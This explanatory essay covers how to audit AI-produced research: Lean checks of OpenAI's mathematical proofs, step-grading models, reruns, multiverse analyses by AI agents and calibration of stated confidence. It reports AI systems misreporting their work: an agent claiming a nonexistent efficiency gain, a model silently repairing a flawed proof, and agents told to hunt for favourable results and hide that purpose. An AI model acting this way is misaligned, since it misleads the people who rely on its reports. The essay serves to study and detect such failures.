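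Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this figure doesn't measure the error rate, because errors come to light only in manuscripts that someone has read closely. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority without a Lean proof.

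Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it at once as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better. A Lean proof can establish that an unreadable paper's theorem is true, but it doesn't make the argument easier to follow. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that it also doesn't show that the result is new or important.

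The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. These failures make no difference for a theorem with a faithful Lean statement, since its proof is valid however many other attempts went wrong. They matter a good deal for the other results, because if a model often writes convincing but faulty proofs, a selection of the most impressive results from 4,000 attempts may contain many of them. Readers who knew the failure rate could judge how sceptical to be.

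### When the theorem passes but the paper does not

A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the argument in the paper it accompanies is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They start with a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof, so a user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

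The usual procedure encourages this. The AI system starts from a theorem and a written proof, drafts a Lean version, and revises it until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the Lean proof establishes the formal theorem, but no step checks whether that proof follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's best-known proof, which it had announced in September. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids and claims that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function by using m + 4 derivatives of another:

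‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives) ≤ C × ‖F‖ (m + 4 derivatives)

The closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5. This is a weaker claim, because it requires control of one more derivative to reach the same conclusion. A bound on the fluid's pressure also differs between the paper and the code, as does its method of proof.

None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the paper's sharper bound in a new proof is relying on a claim that the Lean code does not establish.

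Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone then has to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully. They say that resolving its ambiguities is, in general, harder than determining whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do for every program. An expert can still check the translation of a particular theorem whose statement takes up half a page, but checking an entire paper against thousands of lines of code is much more laborious.

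Sometimes outsiders cannot check any of a proof's steps because they have no access to it. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Models that grade each step

For a proof without a Lean version, or an ordinary written argument, the cheapest check is to have another model grade it. Developers can train a model specifically to do this, and they call the result a process reward model. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a model to estimate the probability p that each step was correct, and then scored the whole solution as

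p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with 20 steps, each with a 0.98 probability of being correct, scores about 0.67. When the researchers generated many solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest score, that solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. With a grader trained only on final answers, the figure was 72.4%.

That experiment tested whether the grader could choose the best of many attempts, whereas an auditor usually has one argument and wants to know where it goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first mistake, if there was one. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the first mistake, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, its score is

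F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that accepts everything has a = 0, so it scores 0. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9% and GPT-4o 61.9%. Both models are long out of date, and current ones would very likely do better on these problems. But the test covers school and competition mathematics, where experts can agree on the first mistake much more easily than in an unreadable research manuscript.

A grader may also make the same errors as the writer, especially if they are the same model or were trained on similar data. Suppose 20 of 100 arguments are wrong and a grader accepts all 80 correct ones. If it catches 90% of the wrong ones, it accepts the other 2, so 2 of the 82 accepted arguments are wrong, or about 2%. Suppose instead that half of the 20 mistakes come from a misconception the grader shares. It misses all 10 of those and, still catching 90% of the rest, misses 1 more, so 11 of the 91 accepted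 arguments are wrong, or about 12%. A grader can have this weakness even if it is highly accurate on other writers' mistakes.

Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, but their prompts told the model that they were concerned about a mistranslation. A model that tends to agree with its user might then find one even if none exists. Their conclusion is convincing because they also compared the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. In an example reported by Information Age, GPT-5.6 Sol called one of OpenAI's high-profile results a serious hallucination. That verdict is a reason to have an expert read the proof, but it doesn't refute the result.

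### Running the code again

A proof assistant cannot establish that a hospital programme lowered readmissions, because that depends on what happened to patients, but an auditor can still check the calculation. The basic method is to run the agent's script on the exact data it used, on a clean computer with the same software versions, and compare every number in the report with the new output. A reported 0.88 matches any computed value from 0.875 to 0.885. If the script uses random numbers, the auditor also needs the seed. Running the agent again is a different test, since it might write a different script.

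The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024, proposes ideas, writes and runs code, and drafts a paper about the results. In an early evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found that 5 of the system's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. In another experiment, which was meant to make an algorithm more efficient, the system claimed an improvement even though the new version used more computing resources. A rerun would reproduce both measurements without revealing this mistake, so an auditor also has to compare the measured resource use with the claim in the paper. The system is now mainly of historical interest, but reproducing a result and checking what a paper claims about it are still separate tasks.

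Later agents produced code that ran much more reliably. Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code in a typical run. For *Kosmos* (Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and rated 79.4% as accurate. The rate depended on where the statement came from:

| Type of statement | Accurate |
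|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which combines or interprets findings | 57.9% |

The figure for synthesis is uncertain because the percentages imply only 19 such statements, of which 11 were accurate. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Still, it makes sense that synthesis would be the weakest category. An auditor can recompute a correlation or look up a citation, but there is no number to recompute when an agent concludes that a correlation and a finding from the literature point to the same cause. Mechanical checks are least useful for synthesis statements, which are often the ones readers care about most.

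Rerunning the code from the Moorfields runs would mostly have confirmed the reported numbers, but it would also have repeated the forbidden injection count and the loss of 184 eyes. To find errors like these, someone has to rewrite the analysis from the study plan without looking at the agent's code.

### Recomputing the hospital's 0.88

Suppose the hospital's agent compared 4,000 patients in the programme with 4,000 patients outside it. An analyst reruns the script and gets 0.88. A second analyst sees only the study plan, which defines a readmission as an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge, and writes a new script. It turns out that the agent had counted planned returns, such as appointments for chemotherapy:

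| | Programme | Comparison | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All returns within 30 days | 704 | 800 | 0.88 |
| Planned returns | 150 | 250 | |
| Unplanned returns | 554 | 550 | 1.01 |

In this case, the apparent benefit comes entirely from planned returns. The rerun could not have detected the error because it used the same definition as the agent. If the new script had also given 0.88, the managers would have had good evidence that the agent's code followed the plan.

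The second script takes more work than the rerun, since someone has to understand the records and have permission to use them. The hospital could have another AI agent write it, preferably one built on a different company's model. This would save a lot of work, but the two agents might misread an ambiguous field in the same way and agree on the wrong number. The managers should therefore have a person who knows the records check the definitions, even if software writes all the code.

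Both scripts also use the same extract of the records, so neither can detect returns to other hospitals that are missing from it. If 96 more programme patients than comparison patients had such returns, adding them would raise the original ratio from 0.88 to exactly 1.

Recomputation also cannot establish that the programme caused a difference. If nurses mostly offered it to patients who were already healthier, every correct script for this comparison could give 0.88 even though the programme had no effect. Other defensible ways of choosing the comparison patients might give different ratios, and rerunning the analysis with the agent's choice would not show how much they differ.

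## Finding and testing the assumptions

Two correct scripts can both give 0.88 and rely on the same false assumption. An assumption is something the derivation needs to be true or acceptable but does not establish. Assumptions get into the hospital's report in several ways, and how to test one depends on how it got in.

| Kind of assumption | Example from the hospital | How to examine it |
|---|---|---|
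| Unstated premise | If the report recommends another year of funding, it assumes that next year's patients will respond as last year's did | Work out what would complete the argument |
| Presupposition of the question | The managers asked whether the programme lowered readmissions, which takes for granted that staff delivered it all year | Check the fact |
| Analytic choice | The agent compared programme patients with other patients from the same year, not with patients from the year before | Run the analysis both ways |
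| Untestable condition | No unrecorded difference between the two groups affects readmissions | Calculate how large the difference would have to be |

### Recovering unstated premises

Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme. For example, "The programme cut readmissions, so the hospital should fund it" needs a further premise, such as "If the programme cut readmissions, the hospital should fund it", before the conclusion follows. Software can search for a missing premise by proposing candidates and testing whether the conclusion follows when each is added.

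Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads the stated premise and the claim, and writes one to three short sentences that lead from one to the other.
2. A parser and a translator turn all the sentences into logical formulas.
3. The system treats two parts of the formulas as the same if they are close in meaning, such as "tiger walks" and "tiger moves", and as opposites if a separate model finds a contradiction.
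4. A solver tests whether the premises could be true while the claim is false. If they could not, the claim follows.

They tested it on short stories and arguments whose missing premises were known. In one story, Jane teaches piano and spends the morning drinking coffee and reading. The missing premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table gives the share of 250 items in each dataset that the solver accepted as complete.

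| Premise added | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The higher scores with generated premises are more likely to come from the solver being bad at recognising a good premise than from the model writing better premises than people do. The solver accepted half of the stories with no premise added, and adding the dataset's own premise made almost no difference. It mostly accepts a claim when parts of the claim resemble parts of the premises, and a longer chain offers more chances of a resemblance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the system also got better at recognising arguments that do not follow. On the stories, its best F1 score for these rose from 0.67 with the dataset's premises to 0.75 with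 three generated steps.

Feng and Hunter's *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) reports a harder test. For each of 420 pairs of statements, the system had to decide whether one supported the other, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was 42.6% without added premises, about 51% with one and 55.5% with four. However, the researchers told the language model whether the claim followed from the premise or contradicted it and asked it to justify that relation, whereas an auditor doesn't know the right answer in advance.

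A model that can justify a known answer can probably justify a wrong one too. If the hospital asks it to connect 0.88 with "fund the programme", it will normally find a connection, and the premise r → f completes the argument whether or not funding is sensible. The method is still useful because it shows people premises they can reject. A manager who reads "a 12% reduction is worth what the programme costs" may know that it is false.

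### Presuppositions in the question

The question "Why did the programme lower readmissions?" presupposes that it did, so an agent that answers without checking may explain something that didn't happen. Developers have tried to prevent this by having a language model list a question's presuppositions, check each one, and correct the user if any is false.

Trying to catch false presuppositions in questions can make a model's answers worse overall, according to Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They tested a range of methods on four sets of questions, some with a false presupposition and some without. Methods that caught more false presuppositions also tended to "correct" more true ones, across model families and sizes.

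To find out why, Wang and colleagues gave the fact-checking models a correct list of presuppositions, so that only the verdicts could be wrong. With web search, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false presuppositions in questions about cancer but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a public database, it rejected 94% of the false ones and accepted 76% of the true ones. The checkers seem to reject whatever they cannot verify. If 13% of presuppositions were false and the cancer figures applied, about five in six of Gemini's rejections would be mistaken.

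The 13% comes from 100 real user questions that the researchers labelled by hand. They used it to weight the scores, which run from 1 to 5:

overall score = 0.13 × score on questions with a false presupposition + 0.87 × score on the others

In an invented example, a trusting method scores 2 on questions with a false presupposition and 5 on the others, for a weighted score of 4.61. A suspicious method scores 5 on questions with a false presupposition and 3.5 on the others, for a weighted score of 3.70. The suspicious method would score higher overall only if more than a third of questions contained a false presupposition. In the actual tests, answering directly without any check had the highest weighted score.

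Because the test used only 100 questions, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 8% to 21%. Wang and colleagues expect it to be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where many users know little about the subject. The result also matters less for an audit than for a chatbot, because an auditor can keep the list of presuppositions and ignore the model's verdicts. For example, a ward nurse could quickly tell the auditor whether the hospital's staff made their follow-up calls all year, which no website records. But the auditor still needs to know how many presuppositions the model would leave off the list, and the fact-checking test did not measure this because the researchers supplied the list.

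### Many analysts, one dataset

Analytic choices are easier to test, because someone can change them and rerun the analysis. Researchers learned how much these choices matter by giving many teams the same data. In the best-known study, which Bertran and colleagues describe, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a later study on immigration and social policy, 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Such studies are rare because they take so much work. One with 164 finance teams took the equivalent of 27 years of labour, according to Gao and Xiao.

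AI agents make the same experiment easy to run. Bertran and colleagues used them to run 4,946 analyses on three datasets: the referee data, a randomised trial of AI-assisted programming, and US election surveys. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so they could not disagree because they were answering different questions. On the survey data, the estimates still ranged from negative to positive.

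The experiment also varied the agent's instructions, which is hard to do with human teams. The researchers gave each of four models five personas. One was neutral, one thought the hypothesis implausible and one thought it plausible. The other two were told to search for specifications that supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these was also told not to mention the purpose of the exercise in its report.

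The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher on the survey data, and 66 points higher on the programming trial, with the most extreme persona than with the most sceptical one. Most of this difference came from the instructions to search. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code, and passed 3,303 runs (67%). It rejected 23% of the neutral persona's runs and 57% of the most extreme persona's. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Bertran and colleagues do not say whether the range of 34 to 66 points covers all runs or only those that passed.

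An audit of individual runs probably would not remove the whole effect, because each surviving analysis may be defensible even though the agent picked it for its result. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested, so it may have shared some of the analysts' tendencies. All four models are now old, and current ones might follow such instructions less readily.

A vendor can get a biased result from an agent without giving it biased instructions. If 30% of neutral runs favour the hospital's programme, a vendor who runs the agent ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable report (1 − 0.7^10). Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. That would reveal the extreme persona, but not that the vendor had discarded nine other runs.

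They also gave agents the written specification of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. The hospital could test its study plan the same way. If 20 agents follow the plan and get ratios between 0.87 and 0.89, the plan leaves little room for choice, though it could still be a bad one.

### Why agreement between agents can mislead

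For one of Gao and Xiao's six hypotheses, the choice between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. Agents that used dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that used shares typically found a fall of 4.6%, and all 150 estimates were statistically significant. For the other five hypotheses, the most important choice explained between 14% and 88% of the variance, so an auditor can't count on finding one choice that accounts for most of the disagreement.

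The agents then received written reviews from two AI reviewers and revised their work. Of the 150 agents, 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis because the revisions went in different directions.

Next, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. This time the spread fell by 80% to 99% within the groups of agents that settled on the same type of measure. However, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were copying the examples, which is convincing because a good argument for one measure would have moved most agents towards it. If the hospital's vendor reports that five agents agree on 0.88, the managers should ask whether the agents had seen one another's reports.

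Independent agents can also agree because they run on the same model. To assess market efficiency, 87% of the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while every agent on Claude Opus 4.6 chose another.

### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the defensible options at each fork instead of recruiting many analysts. The researcher then runs every combination of options, called a specification, and reports how the result varies. Five forks with three options each already give 3^5 = 243 specifications.

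In a small invented multiverse for the hospital, the analyst can choose the comparison patients and decide whether to adjust for previous admissions:

| Comparison patients | Not adjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Same year, outside the programme | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Year before the programme | 0.89 | 1.02 |

With 4,000 patients in each group, the two unadjusted ratios would be statistically significant and the two adjusted ones would not. Gao and Xiao summarise such a grid with three measures:

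- Sign consistency is the share of valid specifications whose effect has the published direction, here 3/4.
- The survival rate is the share that also reach p < 0.05, here 2/4.
- A fork's invalidation rate is the difference between the highest and lowest survival rates among its options. For adjustment, this is 100% − 0%, or 100 percentage points. For the choice of comparison patients it is zero, because half of the specifications survive either way.

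The managers would learn that the choice of comparison patients hardly matters, and that they can rely on the 0.88 only if they believe it needs no adjustment for previous admissions.

Gao and Xiao had AI agents do this for ten published studies from a management journal, with 1,755 specifications in all. The agents first reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, so ordinary recomputation would have raised no alarm. The multiverses gave very different results:

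| Paper | Published direction | Survival | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect was about half the published size |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | It held in every specification with the functional form the paper defended |
| C | 95% | 3% | Significance vanished with standard errors calculated at the level of treatment assignment |
| H | 77% | 0% | No specification passed a test based on the study's own random assignment |
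| E | 22% | 0% | Most specifications pointed the other way |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all surviving specifications failed a further check |

Paper J shows why it is risky to rely on the survival rate. Of its 91 surviving specifications, 90 also showed an "effect" before the treatment, so they were probably measuring a difference that already existed. A specification can seem defensible and give a significant result without measuring the claimed effect.

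In five of the ten papers, the data did not support an explicit assurance in the text. One paper stated that calculating standard errors at the level of treatment assignment did not change the results, but every headline estimate lost statistical significance when the agents calculated them that way. A sentence in the hospital's report such as "results were robust to alternative specifications" should therefore come with the alternative results.

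These ten papers are not a random sample, so they don't show how much published research is fragile. A low survival rate can also result from a dataset too small to produce many significant results, and the measure counts near-identical specifications separately. Cost is now less of an obstacle, since each assessment took 2 to 5 hours of agent time and cost $28 to $96.

### Separation of duties

Because the agents in the first experiment had copied one another, Gao and Xiao divided the assessment so that no agent checks its own work. One agent lists every option a competent researcher might consider, including ones that seem wrong. Another rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It checks whether the option estimates the same quantity as the paper's claim, suits the study's design, and duplicates another option. It must also choose the significance test before anyone has seen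 a result, so it can't pick a test for the result it gives. A third agent writes and runs the code, and another reviews it.

The code reviews found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major errors. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers. People reviewed the setup before each run and also reviewed the final report, but the reviewing agents found the substantive errors first.

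However, the agent that listed the options and the agent that rated them both ran on Claude Opus 5. Separate sessions stop an agent from defending its own earlier choices, but both agents will miss any method the model never learned about.

### Who validates the list of forks

The ratings determine which results count. Of 1,857 options, the validating agents rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. For three papers, they rated the authors' own headline choice invalid. Those authors might well disagree, so it matters whether another validator would give the same ratings.

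Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole procedure. It gave the same rating to 221 of the 334 options they matched between the two lists (66%). Agreement was higher on statistical methods (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%). These figures exclude options that appeared in only one list, so they do not measure how much the lists overlapped.

The two assessments reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On three others, they disagreed about the significance test. The first result in Paper D survived in 78% of specifications in the original assessment and in none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. For Paper H, the survival rate was 0% in the original assessment and 38% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. On Paper I, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a control for an existing difference in trends between the groups, and it found a survival rate of 46%, compared with 10% in the original assessment.

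A third model, GPT-6 Astra, then checked the options for four of the papers. For two of them, it approved none of the available significance tests for the headline result.

Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models. This would help with omissions such as the one in Paper I, where the missing fork made the conclusion look more robust than it was. It would not settle disputes about validity, since a majority vote among models doesn't make a test appropriate. Gao and Xiao leave judgements about validity to researchers, reviewers and editors.

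The hospital has no journal editor, so it would need a statistician with no stake in the programme and someone who knows the records to rate the options before seeing any results. If they published the options they rejected and their reasons for rejecting them, a critic could restore one and rerun the analysis.

### When the data cannot test the assumption

Every specification in a multiverse uses the recorded data, so none can test whether an unrecorded difference explains the result. Perhaps patients who live alone were less likely to join the programme and more likely to be readmitted, and the hospital doesn't record who lives alone. Statisticians call such a factor an unmeasured confounder. Sensitivity analysis can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the result, but it can't establish whether one exists.

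Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a simple version, the E-value, in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. The hospital's 0.88 becomes 1/0.88, or about 1.136, and

E = 1.136 + √(1.136 × 0.136) ≈ 1.53

Living alone could explain the whole effect if patients outside the programme were 1.53 times as likely to live alone as those inside it, and living alone made readmission 1.53 times as likely. Both ratios apply after any adjustments the analysis already makes. A factor with both ratios below 1.53 could not explain the whole effect.

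The formula comes from a limit on how much a confounder can distort a risk ratio. If a is the imbalance between the groups and b is the confounder's effect on readmission, the distortion is at most

a × b / (a + b − 1)

With a and b both at 1.53, this is 1.136, just enough to bring 0.88 up to 1. If one is larger, the other can be smaller. For example, a factor that tripled the risk of readmission would need an imbalance of only about 1.22 to do the same.

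The limit is a worst case. With both figures at 1.53, living alone could produce that much distortion only if every patient outside the programme lived alone. If 30% of them did, compared with 19.6% of those inside, the distortion would be about 1.05, and the corrected ratio would be 0.92 instead of 1.

An E-value of 1.53 isn't very reassuring for the hospital, since a confounder such as frailty could plausibly double the risk of readmission. Chance variation makes the result even more fragile. With 4,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for 0.88 runs from about 0.803 to 0.964, and the E-value for the upper end is only 1.23. A confounder of that strength could make the data compatible with no effect.

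The E-value has the advantage that nobody has to name the confounder, because the limit applies to any unmeasured factor or combination of factors. But it covers only confounding. An agent that wrongly counted planned returns as readmissions would get 0.88 and report the same E-value of 1.53. The E-value also takes only one line of code to calculate, so reporting it is no evidence that anyone considered which confounders were likely.

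### Questions without data

The managers may also have to decide whether to keep the programme or spend the money on two more nurses. This decision depends partly on values, so they have no dataset to reanalyse, but the answer still rests on choices. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a multiverse to such questions in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*.

Their system arranges possible answers as a tree of decisions. For the question "Should we fear death?", the first decision might be whether to ask what death takes away from a person or what it is like to live knowing that we will die. Each option leads to further decisions and eventually to an answer. Users can go back, choose differently and see which decision makes two answers differ. For the hospital, an early decision might be whether the programme's main purpose is to free up beds or to spare patients another stay.

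One AI agent generates the tree, another checks it and a third repairs it. Each option has a written step that the system uses to develop the argument. One check tests whether that step does only what the option told the user it would do. Another tests whether the step is too vague, meaning that it could reasonably lead somewhere else. To check for completeness, a model reads the options at a decision and looks for a plausible one that is missing. If it finds one, the repair agent can add it.

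Ye and colleagues tuned the system with one expert in each of three fields: philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. The automated checks agreed with the expert on 91% of held-out written test cases. Another philosopher might have judged those cases differently, and the researchers state that the checks "do not certify the multiverse". In a study with 15 participants, people said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer. This is evidence that the trees are useful to read, but not that they contain the right decisions.

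The trees are also large. In philosophy, they contained 60 decisions and 140 answers on average, far more than a manager would read before a budget meeting. The bigger limitation for an audit is that the system builds its own answers, so it can show the managers what an answer to their question might assume, but not which assumptions the hospital's agent actually made.

### Why no list is guaranteed to be complete

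None of these methods can guarantee that it has found every assumption in an argument written in ordinary language. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem because nothing else can enter the proof, but ordinary language doesn't restrict what an argument can rely on. A solver can establish that a set of premises is enough to reach a claim, but the agent may have relied on others. The completeness check of Ye and colleagues passes a list when a model can't produce another option, so a model that is worse at finding options would pass more lists.

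A method that biologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many options two independent lists have both missed. Suppose one model lists 40 options, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second list includes half of the first model's options, so it probably includes about half of all the options, which puts the total at about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing.

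This works only if the lists are independent, and models that learned from similar data often have the same gaps. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's first experiment estimated growth by fitting a trend line. Gao and Xiao modelled the experiment on a human study in which 58% of teams used an approach based on relative changes, which no agent tried. Comparing the agents' lists would not have revealed this missing approach. Gao and Xiao suspect that the instructions they gave every agent favoured the trend line by asking for an average change per year.

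The hospital would therefore gain more from consulting people with different motives or knowledge than from adding another copy of the model. A manager who wants to spend the money elsewhere has a reason to look for assumptions that favour the programme. A ward nurse might know that staff stopped making follow-up calls in March, which the agents could not learn from the records if nobody recorded it.

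## Measuring and reporting uncertainty

Once the managers know the assumptions behind the hospital's 0.88, they still need to know how uncertain it is. The report's only guidance is the phrase "90% confidence", which could mean several things. The figures below use the earlier example of 4,000 patients in each group.

| What "90% confidence" could mean | What the hospital's data give |
|---|---|
| The level of a confidence interval, produced by a method that captures the true ratio in 90% of repeated samples | An interval from 0.82 to 0.95 |
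| The probability that the programme lowered readmissions at all | About 99.7%, if chance is the only source of doubt and the managers had no prior view |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is right | Whatever number the model wrote |
| The share of the report's claims that are true | Unknown until someone checks them |

A statistician could therefore correctly write 90% next to the interval or 99.7% next to the claim that the programme helped. If the agent can't point to a calculation behind its figure, the managers should treat the figure as the model's own estimate.

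### Calibration

Nobody can tell from a single report whether 90% was the right figure, because the conclusion is either true or false. A tester needs many past claims. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, so nine in ten of the claims that an agent makes with 90% confidence should be true. Suppose the vendor has checked 100 of its agent's past claims:

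| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each row:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

The Brier score treats each claim separately. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

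Brier = (40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.4² + 30 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.225

Zero is a perfect score on both measures, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. Here, that would mean stating 60% for every claim, which wouldn't help a manager decide which claims to check. The constant 60% has a Brier score of 0.24, slightly worse than 0.225, because the Brier score also depends on how well the stated confidences separate true claims from false ones.

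AUC measures only how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. Here it is the chance that a true claim has a higher stated confidence than a false one, with ties counted as half. The vendor's agent has an AUC of 0.71, while stating 60% confidence for every claim gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Stated confidence on short answers

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

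In one set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true probability comes from US life tables. On the hardest version, where the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole set, the five models marketed as reasoning models did much better, stating 53.5% on average when the true average was 54.2%. The six chat models stated 66.5% on average when the true average was 52.8%.

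ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. A model that knew nothing and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and the one human volunteer had 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, so their stated confidence was less useful than an honest admission of guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models in the test.

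ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That is weak as a comparison of the top two, since their scores are identical to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models below the baseline are better evidence that the two can come apart, because several of them had reasonable accuracy.

The results were far worse on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. The model then attempted them. After removing problems that turned out to be badly stated or already solved, they had 87 left:

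| Stated probability of solving it | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Its AUC was 0.71, so the probabilities were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to try. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

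Some of this overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. If someone keeps only the problems with the highest estimates, many of those estimates will be high by mistake. An agent that reports only its most confident findings will be overconfident for the same reason, and the hospital's managers would normally see only those findings.

### Stated confidence in long reports

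Testers can't easily do the same for long reports, because they would need correct answers to compare the reports with. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) calls direct calibration of open-ended reports largely infeasible for this reason.

Checking the claims one at a time, as the vendor did above, avoids this problem only if the checker is reliable. Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated, but its work is checked by a language model that misjudges one claim in five. Of the claims the agent made with 95% confidence, the checker would pass only 77% (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), so the agent would seem badly overconfident.

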